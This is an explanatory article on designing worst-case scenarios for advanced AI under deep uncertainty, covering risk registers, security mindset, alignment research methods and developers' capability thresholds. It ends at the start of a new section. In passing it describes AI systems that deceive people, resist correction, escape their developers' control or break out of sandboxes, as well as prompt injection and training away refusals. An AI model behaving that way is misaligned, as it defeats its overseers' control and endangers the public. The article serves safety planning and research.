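# Worst-case scenario design under deep uncertainty about future AI capabilities

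## What "worst case" and "deep uncertainty" mean

Worst-case scenario design is the practice of choosing the most severe course of events that a plan must cope with. Dike builders do it when they pick the flood their dike must hold back, and banks do it when they test whether they would survive a crash. People preparing for advanced artificial intelligence (AI) do it too, including government emergency planners, safety teams at AI companies and academic researchers. Their task is difficult because the severity of an AI disaster depends heavily on the capabilities of future systems, meaning what those systems can do with the tools and access they have. Dike builders can look up past water levels, but there is no comparable record for AI systems that have not been built yet.

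### Every worst case has a limit

No scenario is the absolute worst, because someone can always add another week of blackout or a second city. Specialists in earthquakes and in storms will each describe a terrible disaster of their own kind, but probably neither will describe both happening on the same day. So a worst case always depends on what the planner counts as possible or plausible, and changing that limit changes the scenario. Sometimes the limit is a convention. Environmental engineers who deal with dangerous chemicals define their worst case as the largest release from the failure of a single vessel or pipe, even though two vessels could fail together.

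National risk registers, which list the emergencies a government prepares for, set the limit more deliberately. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is the public version of an internal assessment of the gravest risks to the country. For each risk, officials write a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines as the worst plausible version of that risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes. In the scenario for a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen, half the population falls ill, though the government concedes that the true share could be higher. In the river flooding scenario, a large urban area stays flooded for two weeks and loses electricity and telecommunications for several weeks. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, written for the 2023 register, explains that officials exclude the extremes because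 public bodies need scenarios that let them plan proportionately.

A reasonable worst case is not a forecast of what is most likely to happen, as the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) warns about its own scenarios. But it does not have to be improbable either. The UK government puts the chance of its pandemic scenario at between 5 and 25 percent over five years.

Deciding what counts as "plausible" is harder. Under an older guide, released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), officials writing these scenarios were to describe a "challenging yet plausible" version of each risk and support it with evidence such as intelligence reports, good data or historical precedent. To be included, a risk generally needed at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of occurring in the next year. An attack could instead qualify if credible evidence showed that someone had the intent and ability to carry it out and that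 the country was vulnerable. Officials could also leave out a risk if they had too little evidence to assess it.

That last ground for exclusion matters most for AI. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) argues that the likelihood floor and two-year horizon exclude the novel risks that advanced AI brings, although some forecasts now put those risks well above the floor. This criticism is somewhat too broad. The government now judges accidents and other non-malicious risks over five years, and an AI-assisted attack could enter the register under the rules for attacks. But an AI system that escapes its developer's control has no human attacker behind it and no precedent on that scale, so anyone proposing it for the register has to estimate its likelihood without a historical record. In February 2026 a member of parliament asked whether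 the next register would include such loss-of-control scenarios. In the written answer *Artificial Intelligence*, the minister, Jarvis (2026), pointed to the treatment of AI as a "chronic" risk, the government's term for a long-term pressure rather than a sudden emergency. The July 2026 guide keeps AI in that class, while noting that it can make cyber attacks faster and easier to launch.

A limit can also fail because it focuses planners on one version of a disaster. Mengesha and colleagues recount that an influenza pandemic topped the British risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not allow for spread by people without symptoms, a defining feature of Covid-19. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry has since recommended that governments in the UK stop relying on single reasonable worst cases and assess a wider range of scenarios.

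### Worst opponent or worst outcome

In writing about AI, "worst" has two meanings that lead to different plans. One describes the opponent. A security engineer may assume the most capable and most hostile system that the safeguards might have to withstand, much as a computer scientist rates an algorithm by the input on which it runs slowest. This meaning does not cover how much harm would follow if the safeguards failed.

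The other meaning of "worst case" is based on how bad an outcome would be. *An introduction to worst-case AI safety* uses the phrase this way to describe technical work on preventing "s-risks", or risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. The essay contrasts this work with alignment, the attempt to build AI systems that reliably pursue human values. An advanced system could cause vast suffering as a means to some other end, or a conflict between AI systems, or between AI and people, could escalate until one side carries out a terrible threat. Neither route requires an AI to escape human control. For example, an AI under its owner's full control could make the threat on the owner's behalf. Conversely, a highly capable, hostile system might defeat every safeguard but cause only an expensive outage.

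People disagree about how much the two meanings differ in practice. The essay argues that it would be a striking coincidence if alignment work, which has a different goal, were also the most effective way to prevent suffering. One commenter objected that general tools often serve many purposes, as a single search algorithm answers every sort of query. Another granted the point but worried that a near miss, an AI that has absorbed most human values but gets a few badly wrong, might produce worse outcomes than an AI that nobody tried to align. A further reply doubted that near misses are the greater danger, since an entirely misaligned system could also cause suffering by accident or get into conflicts. The essay treats alignment work and suffering prevention as complementary. Planners still need to know which meaning of "worst" applies, because testing safeguards requires assuming the strongest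 opponent, while choosing among possible futures requires ranking outcomes.

### From risk to unawareness

Planners also differ in what they do not know. A small decision table can show this, using an example from *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021), by the philosophers Steele and Stefánsson. A conservationist wants to rid the land of prickly pear, an invasive cactus. She can release a moth that may eat it or keep digging it up by hand.

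| | The moth eats the cactus | The moth leaves the cactus alone |
|---|---|---|
| Release the moth | Cactus eradicated | Cactus thrives, money wasted |
| Keep digging | Cactus thrives | Cactus thrives |

The columns are ways the world might be, and she cannot choose among them. If she has good grounds for assigning each column a probability, she faces **risk**. Some AI problems are like this. A bank whose fraud detector has screened ten million payments can measure how often it blocked honest ones and expect about the same rate next month, as long as customers and criminals behave as before.

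When the columns are known but their probabilities are not, the result is **Knightian uncertainty**, named after the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 reserved the word "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure. Knight did not state that the possible events must be known, though his account implies it. One example is whether someone will steal the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of a particular AI model this year. The two possible answers are clear, but there are too few comparable cases to work out the odds.

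The difference affects how people choose, as a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg shows. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mix. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single set of probabilities can justify both choices. The first makes sense only if red is more probable than black. Yellow is in both options of the second, so that choice makes sense only if black is more probable than red. People evidently don't treat an unknown probability as a low one.

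**Deep uncertainty** goes further. In RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, the research organisation defines it as a situation in which experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, one or more of these:

- the right model of how the important forces affect each other;
- the probabilities of the main variables;
- how to value the possible outcomes.

In terms of the table, people now disagree about what belongs in each cell and how good or bad it is, as well as about the numbers above the columns. The arrival of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work, raises all three disagreements. Specialists disagree about whether AI that does AI research would speed up its own improvement or run short of chips and electricity, how much risk of catastrophe to accept for faster medical progress, and when such AI will arrive.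 *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that forecasts have moved earlier and that the gap between optimists and pessimists has narrowed, but it finds that reasonable experts still disagree on substantive grounds. Mengesha and colleagues put the disagreement over timelines at orders of magnitude, which is too wide to budget around.

Because the definition includes disagreement, deep uncertainty can exist even when everyone involved feels sure. People can still give probabilities under deep uncertainty. In climate research, some scientists have argued that when experts decline to give probabilities, everyone else invents worse ones, and the same argument applies to AI. But a probability based on one side's model does little to settle the question for people who reject that model.

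At the far end of the ladder a column is missing altogether. The conservationist has no entry for the possibility that the moth will turn to native plants and become a pest itself. Steele and Stefánsson call this limited awareness; **unawareness** is the shorter name. By their definition, a person is aware of a possibility if she could take it into account in the decision at hand without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. The gap may be a lapse of attention or a limit of the science of the day. When Iceland built its first hydropower plant in 1904, the decision-makers did not count a lower contribution to climate change among its advantages over imported coal, although today that looks like one of the best reasons for the choice. (The moth, as it happens, did its job in Australia in the 1920s. Some other imported species did not turn out so well.)

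An AI example has to come from the past, because nobody can name a danger they are still unaware of. A security team listing the dangers of AI in 2015 would probably not have included prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page and an AI assistant that reads the page obeys them. The products that made the attack worth attempting did not yet exist.

Many specialists in deep uncertainty count such unknown unknowns as its most extreme form. Keeping the two apart is useful in practice because analysts can test a plan against rival models, but not against a possibility that nobody has put into any model. Some preparation for unknown unknowns is still possible. Steele and Stefánsson argue that people can foresee that their list of possibilities will grow without foreseeing what will be added. They expect this especially with new and radical technologies, a category that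 seems to include AI. Their example is reflecting sunlight to cool the planet.

### Hazard, vulnerability and exposure

Uncertainty about an outside danger may matter less if other parts of the disaster are easier to see. Suppose equally strong earthquakes strike two cities. The shaking is the **hazard**, the outside source of danger. One city has reinforced buildings and residents who have practised what to do. The other has old brick houses and a single hospital, and many more people die there. The second city has greater **vulnerability**, meaning weaknesses in people, institutions or infrastructure that make a hazard more damaging. **Exposure** is the extent to which the hazard can reach what is vulnerable. If half of the brick city lay beyond the reach of the shaking, its houses would be just as weak, but far fewer would fall. Some planners estimate risk by multiplying hazard, vulnerability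 and exposure.

Flood risk in England shows the same division. The Environment Agency estimates that 6.3 million properties are in areas at risk of flooding, which is a measure of exposure. Vulnerability varies between households. A tenant may have no right to fit a flood barrier or raise the power sockets, and an elderly neighbour may be unable to leave quickly.

With AI, the hazard might be an AI-assisted attack on a waterworks. Outdated control software makes the plant vulnerable. An internet connection exposes it, and without one a remote attack is much harder, however bad the software. Attackers look for weak targets, so vulnerability can make an attack more likely as well as more damaging, whereas it has no effect on the likelihood of an earthquake. British officials therefore weigh attackers' intent and ability together with the target's vulnerability when they estimate the likelihood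 of malicious risks.

### Predicting and adapting

Planners usually predict and then act. They estimate what is coming, rank the dangers by likelihood and impact, and prepare for those at the top. This works when the estimates are good. Forecasters of Channel Tunnel traffic mostly left out budget airlines and ferry price cuts, and twenty years after the tunnel opened in 1994, it still had not reached the passenger numbers they had predicted. RAND argues that the method encourages overconfidence and produces policies that are brittle when surprises come. The alternative is to monitor and adapt. Planners look for a robust plan, one that does acceptably well across many futures even if it is the best in none, and agree beforehand on signposts, observable signs that the plan needs revision. Mengesha and colleagues find that governments still mostly prepare for AI by predicting and then acting.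 They see a partial remedy in the "if-then commitments" of AI developers, who promise stronger safeguards once a system reaches a stated level of dangerous ability, whenever that may be. But adapting takes time, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that on the shortest credible timelines many preparations may not be ready.

Even an adaptive plan has to start from some set of disasters, and planners have to decide how bad the worst of them may be. A dike builder can use records of past floods to decide. Future AI capabilities are unknown, so planners also have to choose what to base the worst case on. The candidates include an opponent of unlimited ability, the measured trend in what AI systems can do, the weak points of the societies that will use them, and the disasters that people already fear.

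## Assuming an AI of unlimited ability that works against us

Planning against an AI opponent of unlimited ability requires less knowledge of the future than any of the alternatives. The plan is supposed to hold whatever AI systems can do, so the planner doesn't need to forecast their abilities in five years. The approach comes from computer security, where engineers protect systems against unknown attackers who may be cleverer than they are.

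### Chance and deliberate search

The security specialist Bruce Schneier (2008), in *The Security Mindset*, recalls opening a toy ant farm with a friend and finding a card to fill in so that the company could mail the ants. His friend was surprised that ants came by mail, but Schneier found it more interesting that the company would send live ants to anyone he named. People with a **security mindset** look at a working system and ask what else someone could make it do.

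Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explains why this assumption matters in MIRI's fictional dialogue *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017). Someone searching for a flaw may find it even when it is too rare to turn up by accident. For example, a program that accepts one kilobyte of input has 2^8000 possible inputs, or about 10^2400. If 10^100 of them make it misbehave, that is one input in 10^2300. At a billion random inputs per second, the program will not receive a bad one before the end of the universe. But someone who understands the program may be able to work out a bad input directly.

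Flaws found in real software support this. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company's AI model Claude Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without catching the problem. The model also found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its strong security.

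Yudkowsky uses the name "ordinary paranoia" for the habit of imagining attacks and blocking them. Security mindset adds a distrust of one's own assumptions. An ordinary paranoid worries that an attacker will read the file of users' passwords, so she encrypts it and hides the key elsewhere on the disk. The computer can still decrypt the file, though, and an attacker might trick it into doing so. Seven keys in seven hiding places would help little, because a bug that lets the attacker read the disk probably exposes them all. It is better to store only a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled version that the computer can check but cannot turn back into the password. The design no longer depends on nobody reading the file. (Engineers still protect the file, in case the hash turns out to be weak.)

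Yudkowsky applies this to AI. When someone told him that an AI system was unlikely to gain power very fast while running unattended overnight, he answered that designers should not have to guess. If a system would hurt people at some speed of improvement, its designers have written the wrong code. Arbital's *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, an online reference entry by Yudkowsky and others, extends this to the extreme case. Designers are to suppose that their AI suddenly knows every fact and can bring about any outcome it chooses. If that would end in catastrophe, they should treat it as a bug, even if nobody expects such a leap in power. Similarly, if NASA found that a rocket's engines would explode whenever four planets lined up, its engineers would fix the program even if the next alignment were a century away.

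### Refusing to assume a ceiling

A milder version of the idea appears in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles*, the 23 "Asilomar principles" of 2017. Under the nineteenth, "capability caution", people should "avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities", since there is no consensus about them. The California Legislature's resolution *Asilomar AI Principles* (2023) repeats it word for word.

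Declining to assume a limit is weaker than assuming there is none, but people easily go from the first to the second. In *How Smart Can AI Get?*, Conn (2017) interviewed AI researchers about the principle and took it to mean that assuming no upper limits is safer until there is concrete evidence. One of them, Roman Yampolskiy, compared this with cryptography, where researchers assume the worst case by default. He said that if the assumption about AI proved wrong, "we will still be in great shape".

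In *The capability caution principle and the principle of maximal awkwardness*, Anders Sandberg argues that designers should prepare for the most awkward possibility instead of the most reassuring one, just as someone testing a new explosive stands as far away as possible. In most projects the awkward possibility is that nothing works, but for AI safety it is that the technology succeeds radically and soon. Sandberg concedes that wild dreams about AI have rarely come true, but he gives more weight to the size of the possible loss than to its probability, as people do when they insure a house that will almost certainly not burn down today. He argues that anyone who wants to ignore a risk needs good reasons to think it improbable, and that uncertainty is not a good reason.

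Sandberg also applies the principle to AIs meant to help us. Some abilities may have low limits, so nobody should count on a brilliant AI to solve the safety problem, for example by monitoring another brilliant AI. A cautious planner therefore assumes that a helpful AI will have low ability, even while assuming that a hostile one will have high ability.

Yampolskiy's remark is harder to defend, because over-preparing has drawbacks. Dan Weld, another of Conn's interviewees, accepted the principle but feared that it would distract people from nearer problems, such as job losses and terrorists using AI. Caution also slows engineers down. In Yudkowsky's sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a security professional says that building a novel system securely takes at least 50 percent longer or two years longer, whichever is less. She adds that OpenBSD cannot do a tenth of what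 Ubuntu, a general-purpose operating system, does.

Designing for the worst case is not always worth the extra expense. One commenter on *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* noted that many firms accept small, steady losses to fraud every year rather than build the elaborate defences that security experts would like. Yudkowsky's security professional partly agrees. She thinks that if a product's failure can't destroy anything important, its makers do better to fix bugs as they appear. Sandberg's argument is strongest for losses that nobody could recover from.

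### Six reasons for assuming the worst

People make worst-case assumptions about AI for different reasons, and evidence against one reason may not weaken another. Buck Shlegeris distinguishes six such reasons in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*.

One reason to make this assumption is that an AI may be searching for ways to cause harm. If ten clever people check a misaligned AI's proposed actions for hidden traps, the AI will probably find something harmful that they miss. Even if only a tiny share of its possible actions are disastrous, their rarity doesn't protect us when the AI is looking for them. To refute this argument, a critic has to show that nothing is selecting for harmful actions, that no such actions exist, or that they are too hard for even this AI to find.

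Most of the possibilities may also be bad when no opponent is choosing among them. Training is a search through a vast number of possible models, and some researchers argue that most of those it could find would be misaligned. But training does not select models for being dangerous, so the risk depends on how common the dangerous ones are. If half of the models it might find were safe, people would have about a 50 percent chance of getting a safe one, and making dangerous models half as common would halve the risk. Shlegeris admits to having confused this case with that of an active opponent, against whom removing most of the flaws achieves little if one usable flaw remains.

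Evidence about what training produces could refute the claim that most possibilities are bad. Readers debated this in the comments on Paul Christiano's *My research methodology*, an essay on alignment research. One pointed out that most possible bridge designs would collapse, yet a bet that a newly finished bridge will stand almost always wins. The reply was that someone has to know how to design a bridge that stands, and nobody yet knows how to do the equivalent for AI.

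Some researchers assume the worst because they want a general solution. The inventors of public-key cryptography asked how two people could communicate privately if an eavesdropper read every message between them. They did not think that everyone was always watched this closely, but a method that worked against such an eavesdropper would also work in easier conditions, whereas a method designed for those might fail in harder ones. The assumption can therefore be useful even if it is unrealistic, though a proof that it makes the problem unsolvable would be a good objection.

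A fourth reason is that work on bad scenarios may make the most difference. This argument is mathematical and depends on an estimate of how likely disaster already is, so a critic can dispute either the mathematics or the estimate.

Many unlikely failures can also add up to a large risk. Shlegeris's example is a terrorist who joins the team labelling an AI's training data and corrupts the labels. He doubts this will happen, but guesses that a hundred other stories are as plausible. If each had a 1 percent chance, independently of the rest, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent. At 0.01 percent each, it would be about 1 percent. A critic can therefore dispute the length of the list, the individual probabilities or the claim that any one failure would be enough to cause disaster.

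Finally, people tend to be too optimistic about their plans, as the forecasters of Channel Tunnel traffic were. Shlegeris states this reason in a single sentence and credits it to Ryan Greenblatt. It would no longer apply if the planners had a good track record or had already allowed for their optimism.

In her suggestions on the post, Mary Phuong proposed separating the question of when people should believe that things will go badly from the question of when they should choose to work on the cases where things do, however common those are. People have reason to expect bad outcomes when they face an active opponent, when most of the possibilities are bad, or when their plans are over-optimistic. They have reason to work on bad cases when they want a general solution or are looking for the most useful work. The long list of unlikely failures involves both questions, because each failure is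 improbable but the chance that at least one happens may not be small. The objection that a scenario is far-fetched counts against believing it will happen, but someone who has only chosen to work on it can agree and carry on.

### Where effort makes the most difference

The argument from usefulness starts with a curve. Let *a* be the progress that researchers have made on AI safety and *d* the difficulty of the problem. Suppose that the chance of success, *p*, is a logistic function of the gap between them:

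p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − d))

The curve is S-shaped, nearly flat at both ends and steepest in the middle. Its slope, the gain in *p* from a little more progress, is p(1 − p). That is 0.25 when *p* is 0.5, 0.09 when *p* is 0.1, and about 0.01 when *p* is 0.01 or 0.99. Extra work therefore does about 25 times as much good at even odds as when success or failure is almost certain.

Yudkowsky's sequel illustrates the flat lower end with a start-up whose leader takes no interest in security. The odds against his building a secure product are a million to one. Good advice might improve them fivefold, to 200,000 to one. The same improvement would raise another project's chance of success from 15 percent to about 47 percent.

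Whether this favours bad scenarios depends on what a planner already expects. Suppose an optimist gives an 80 percent chance to a mild world, where the risk of disaster is 1 percent, and a 20 percent chance to a harsh world, where the risk is 50 percent. Her overall estimate of the risk is about 11 percent. A unit of progress that helps only in the harsh world is worth 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05, and one that helps only in the mild world is worth 0.8 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.008. She should therefore work on the harsh world, where the risk is well above her overall estimate.

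Suppose a pessimist gives an 80 percent chance to a world where disaster is 99 percent likely and a 20 percent chance to one where it is 50 percent likely. By the same calculation, his effort should still go to the second world, but that world is better than he expects. So the argument is a reason to focus on surprisingly bad scenarios only for people who think disaster is less than 50 percent likely. Shlegeris says this group includes many prominent alignment researchers.

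Even for an optimist, the argument does not extend to an unlimited opponent. If she gave the harsh world only a 2 percent chance, work on it would be worth 0.005, about half as much as work on the mild one. In a world where defeat is practically certain, extra work barely changes the chance of success. The argument also assumes a particular curve relating work to the chance of success. Owen Cotton-Barratt has argued that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, the expected benefits often grow roughly with the logarithm of the resources invested. On that model, the next unit of work is worth most where people have invested least, whether or not the odds of success there are even.

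### An opponent without limits always wins

In *This World of Ours*, a satirical column, the Microsoft researcher James Mickens (2014) divides attackers into Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, and not-Mossad. He writes that a good password and some common sense will probably be enough against not-Mossad. For Mossad he suggests magical amulets or moving into a submarine, and expects those to fail too. He also mocks security papers for giving their villains "fantastic (yet oddly constrained) powers", but without those constraints the problems in the papers would have no solution. An opponent that can do anything can defeat any defence, so a planner who assumes such an opponent cannot tell a good defence from a bad one.

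Cryptographers also limit the adversary they design against. They assume an eavesdropper who can intercept every message but cannot try every possible key, because unlimited computing power would break public-key encryption. An older method, the one-time pad, combines the message with a random key of the same length. It withstands unlimited computing power, but only if the eavesdropper never sees the key.

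Yudkowsky's omnipotence test avoids the difficulty by testing the AI itself rather than a defence against it. An all-powerful AI passes if it does no harm or stops safely, even though nothing outside it could restrain it. This gives designers a demanding goal, but it does not help planners who have to assume that the AI is already working against people, because such an AI fails automatically. For that case, the Arbital entry drops the assumption of unlimited ability and adds a second layer of precautions, which should prevent total catastrophe as long as the AI has realistic amounts of power and cannot break the known laws of physics.

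A critic of the test asked whether a system must stay safe even if one of its parts becomes omniscient and the others do not. He doubted that large gaps in power between the parts would go unnoticed, and thought that designers could say fairly precisely how large a gap was tolerable. Yudkowsky replied that a good design would detect the gap and stop safely. They disagreed over whether an improbable gap still needed a safeguard.

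Physics provides the firmest limit. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson point to chaotic systems such as the weather, in which small errors grow exponentially. After about ten days, detailed forecasts do worse than guesses based on past climate. If the error doubled every day, measuring the atmosphere a thousand times more accurately would extend the forecast by only ten days. Uncertainty at the scale of atoms rules out perfect measurement, even for an unlimited intelligence. Heninger and Johnson suspect that chaos in the brain also makes some human behaviour unpredictable, which would make people harder to manipulate.

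The limit that physics places on prediction is too loose to help a planner much, because an AI that obeys the laws of physics could still far outperform every human institution. Commenters answered that intelligence is largely a matter of steering events, which often doesn't require long-range prediction. People cope with whatever weather comes, and an expert pinball player keeps the ball where the flippers can control it.

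Planners therefore need to assume tighter limits on how much time an AI has before people respond, which networks, machines and people it can reach, and how much computing power it can use. Each choice produces a different worst case. Shlegeris, for instance, shares Yudkowsky's attitude towards an active opponent, but gives less weight to the possibility that an AI becomes superintelligent during training and exploits unknown physics. Some developers set their limits by measuring AIs against capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which they have promised stronger safeguards. Security mindset is still useful after a planner has chosen the limits, because she can write them down as assumptions and ask what would happen if each were false.

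### Pessimism as a research method

Designing against a hostile AI can be informative even for people who don't believe one will exist. Christiano's essay describes his search for ways to train AI that avoid "egregious misalignment", meaning an AI that strategically deceives people and resists correction. He proposes a training method, then tries to invent a plausible story in which it produces such an AI. One story is enough to reject the method, even if he doesn't know whether it would ever happen. Inventing a story is often quicker than finding out how a method behaves in practice. A method that survived many such attempts would also have a good chance of working on future systems, whatever form they take.

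The stories must still be plausible, which limits what they can assume. In one of Christiano's stories, an AI predicted events by simulating the world in atomic detail. The story contradicted itself, because the simulation would have had to include the computer running it. A less extreme version had no such contradiction, so he went back to improving the training method. When a story conflicts with something he knows about the world, he can discard the story and add that fact to his list of assumptions.

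Christiano guessed that he had a 25 to 50 percent chance of finding a method for which nobody could tell a plausible story of failure. He expected that even an unsuccessful search would probably identify simple situations in which misalignment seems unavoidable. He also saw perhaps a 50 percent chance that no big theoretical insights were coming and only experiments would matter, so he wanted theoretical and experimental work to proceed together.

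Assuming an AI of unlimited ability that works against us risks setting a standard that nothing can meet. The "no free lunch" theorems in machine learning are a well-known example of this problem. They show that, averaged over every conceivable world, no learning method predicts better than any other, so a researcher who demands good predictions in every world will reject every method. She can then relax the assumption and try again, having lost perhaps a few months. Emergency planners have less freedom to do this, because under the same assumption they would be buying equipment to use against an opponent that no equipment can stop.

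## Defining the worst case by measured and expected capabilities

Most companies that build the most capable AI models limit their worst case to what a model can do, or what they expect the next one to do. They pick an ability that would make a particular catastrophe much easier to cause, test new models for it, and promise stronger safeguards for any model that has it. The first of these policies, often called "frontier safety frameworks", appeared in late 2023, and twelve companies had published one by the end of 2025.

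### From a harm to a safeguard

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of if-then commitments in 2023, works through an example in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). He starts with a harm, a catastrophe caused by a chemical or biological weapon, and then sets out a threat model. Few people have the expertise to make such a weapon, and fewer still would want to. A capable enough AI model could give anyone expert advice, which would greatly increase the number of people able to make one. He imagines a user with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend, and no relevant experience.

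Under this threat model, the dangerous ability is advising this person well enough that an attempt would have a substantial chance of success. To turn that into a capability threshold, which Karnofsky calls a "tripwire", a developer has to decide what counts as substantial. He suggests more than 10 percent.

The ideal test of whether a model helps novices build a weapon would give some novices the model and others only textbooks and search engines, then count how many in each group succeeded, but nobody can run that experiment. Researchers can substitute a harmless laboratory task of similar difficulty, as a trial with novices has since done, or ask a human expert to play the part of a future model and see where advice helps most. Most tests, such as sets of questions about biology, are much cheaper and easier than the real task. A model that fails them probably can't do the real task either,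 but a pass is weaker evidence because the model may have memorised similar questions.

Tests can also make a model look safer than it is. The model may do better with different prompts, further training or extra tools, so testers have to work hard to draw out its best performance. Karnofsky therefore recommends a safety margin, with developers bringing in the safeguards once tests suggest that the threshold is near.

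In his example, a developer may release a model with this ability only if determined users reliably fail to get the dangerous advice from the released version. The developer must also store the weights so securely that terrorists are very unlikely to steal them, since anyone who has the weights can undo a model's training to refuse. A developer that can't do both should neither release nor keep the model. In practice, that probably means pausing development as its models approach the threshold.

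### A promise without a date

Under each of Karnofsky's if-then commitments, if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay the model if they are not ready. The commitment does not depend on when X arrives, so someone who expects X next year and someone who doubts it will ever come can both support it. The first expects strong safeguards soon, while the second expects developers to run some tests and do little else.

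This approach avoids one of the disagreements that make up deep uncertainty, over how likely an ability is to appear by a given year. People still have to agree that the ability would be dangerous and that the safeguards are justified, and Karnofsky accepts that not everyone will. Some people think the risks are so large and so close that no framework of this kind could be cautious enough, while others doubt that anyone can usefully weigh a technology's harms and benefits in advance.

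A developer can promise to pause at a capability threshold until its safeguards are ready without forecasting when it will get there, but it needs a forecast to avoid a long pause, because safeguards take time to build. Karnofsky counts it as a benefit that a company can work backwards from the year it expects to reach a threshold, and hire and build accordingly. If the company reaches the threshold earlier than it expected, it will have to wait for its safeguards, possibly while its competitors carry on.

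### Anthropic's two biology thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is an example of such a commitment. The company rewrote the policy as version 3.0 in February 2026 and has amended it several times since. Version 3.4, which took effect in July, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets help | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | A well-funded team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes |
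| What the model adds | Significant help in making or obtaining a known kind of weapon and using it | A substitute for one of the few hundred specialists whose skill a new kind of weapon would require |
| Possible harm | Catastrophic damage | Consequences like those of Covid-19, or worse |
| Anthropic's own plan | Filters on dangerous requests, vetting of exempt users, a continuing search for ways around the filters, and security for the weights | Protections at least as strong across a wider range of uses, and advice to policymakers on the most worrying threats |

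For the higher threshold, Anthropic compares the team's prospects with what they would be if only the best AI models of 2023 were available. Comparing them with prospects under the previous month's model would be misleading, because many small improvements might together cross the threshold without any single one appearing to cross it.

In September 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold. It decided that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed the higher one, but called this judgment much less clear than for earlier models and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic came to the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, again with some uncertainty, and about Mythos 5.2 in November.

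The evidence on Mythos 5.2 was mixed. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes results from the model's system card, the developer's report on its tests. In two research exercises, 27 of 32 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model tended to overrate the novelty of small changes to existing work. Mowshowitz agreed that the model had not crossed the higher threshold.

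Anthropic restricts its models without waiting for them to cross a capability threshold. It offers the same underlying model as Fable to the public and as Mythos to vetted organisations. It launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, and in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Anthropic explains that skilled attackers can make dangerous work look like ordinary research. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable 5.2 still blocks most biology research tasks, and Anthropic answers them with an older model. This wide safety margin means that honest biologists can't use the best model for most of their research unless they apply for access.

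Anthropic's formal promise has become weaker, however. Before version 3.0, the company promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did. It now separates its own plans from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. It argues that if careful developers paused and the rest did not, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It still promises to delay its most advanced models in some circumstances, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. The action that Anthropic's if-then commitment requires therefore depends partly on its rivals. Karnofsky had suggested in 2024 that voluntary commitments could include an "escape clause" for a developer about to lose its lead to a less careful one.

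### When anyone can download the weights

A developer can add filters later if it still controls the model. Once it publishes the weights, it can't recall them or stop people from training away the refusals, so it has to consider the worst case before release. OpenAI did this in August 2025 for its open-weight model gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes how Wallace and colleagues at the company imitated a skilled, well-equipped misuser by training the model to be as capable as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. They then compared it with other models.

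Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed-weight model that OpenAI had placed below its "high" threshold in both fields. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might slightly increase what people could do in biology, but it did not advance the frontier by much. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

This worst case assumed an attacker limited to the methods available in the summer of 2025, and people may later find better ways to train the same weights. The comparison with other open models also has a weakness, because if each developer adds only a little to the capabilities its rivals have already released, those capabilities can rise a long way without any single release looking dangerous. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) warn in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that standards could slip collectively in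 this way when companies measure risk relative to competitors, as several do.

### Someone who can act

The best argument for capability thresholds is that they assign a duty to the organisation that can carry it out and specify the test result that triggers it. A developer can test a model months before release and hold it back, while a government emergency planner may first hear about the model on the day it is released. Outsiders can also test models before release. The UK AI Security Institute and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, were among those that tested Mythos 5.2 before Anthropic released it.

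Thresholds also give legislators something to enforce. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. In the European Union, developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice that requires a framework. Stelling and colleagues caution that what counts as a violation in California is still legally unclear. Even so, an auditor can check whether a company ran its tests and did what it promised, while a plan against an opponent of unlimited ability offers nothing comparable to check.

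Karnofsky regards the voluntary policies as prototypes for regulation. He does not expect them to restrain companies for long when there is a lot of money to be made, and he thinks the framework will eventually need outside auditors, laws and probably international coordination.

### Ability is only one part of risk

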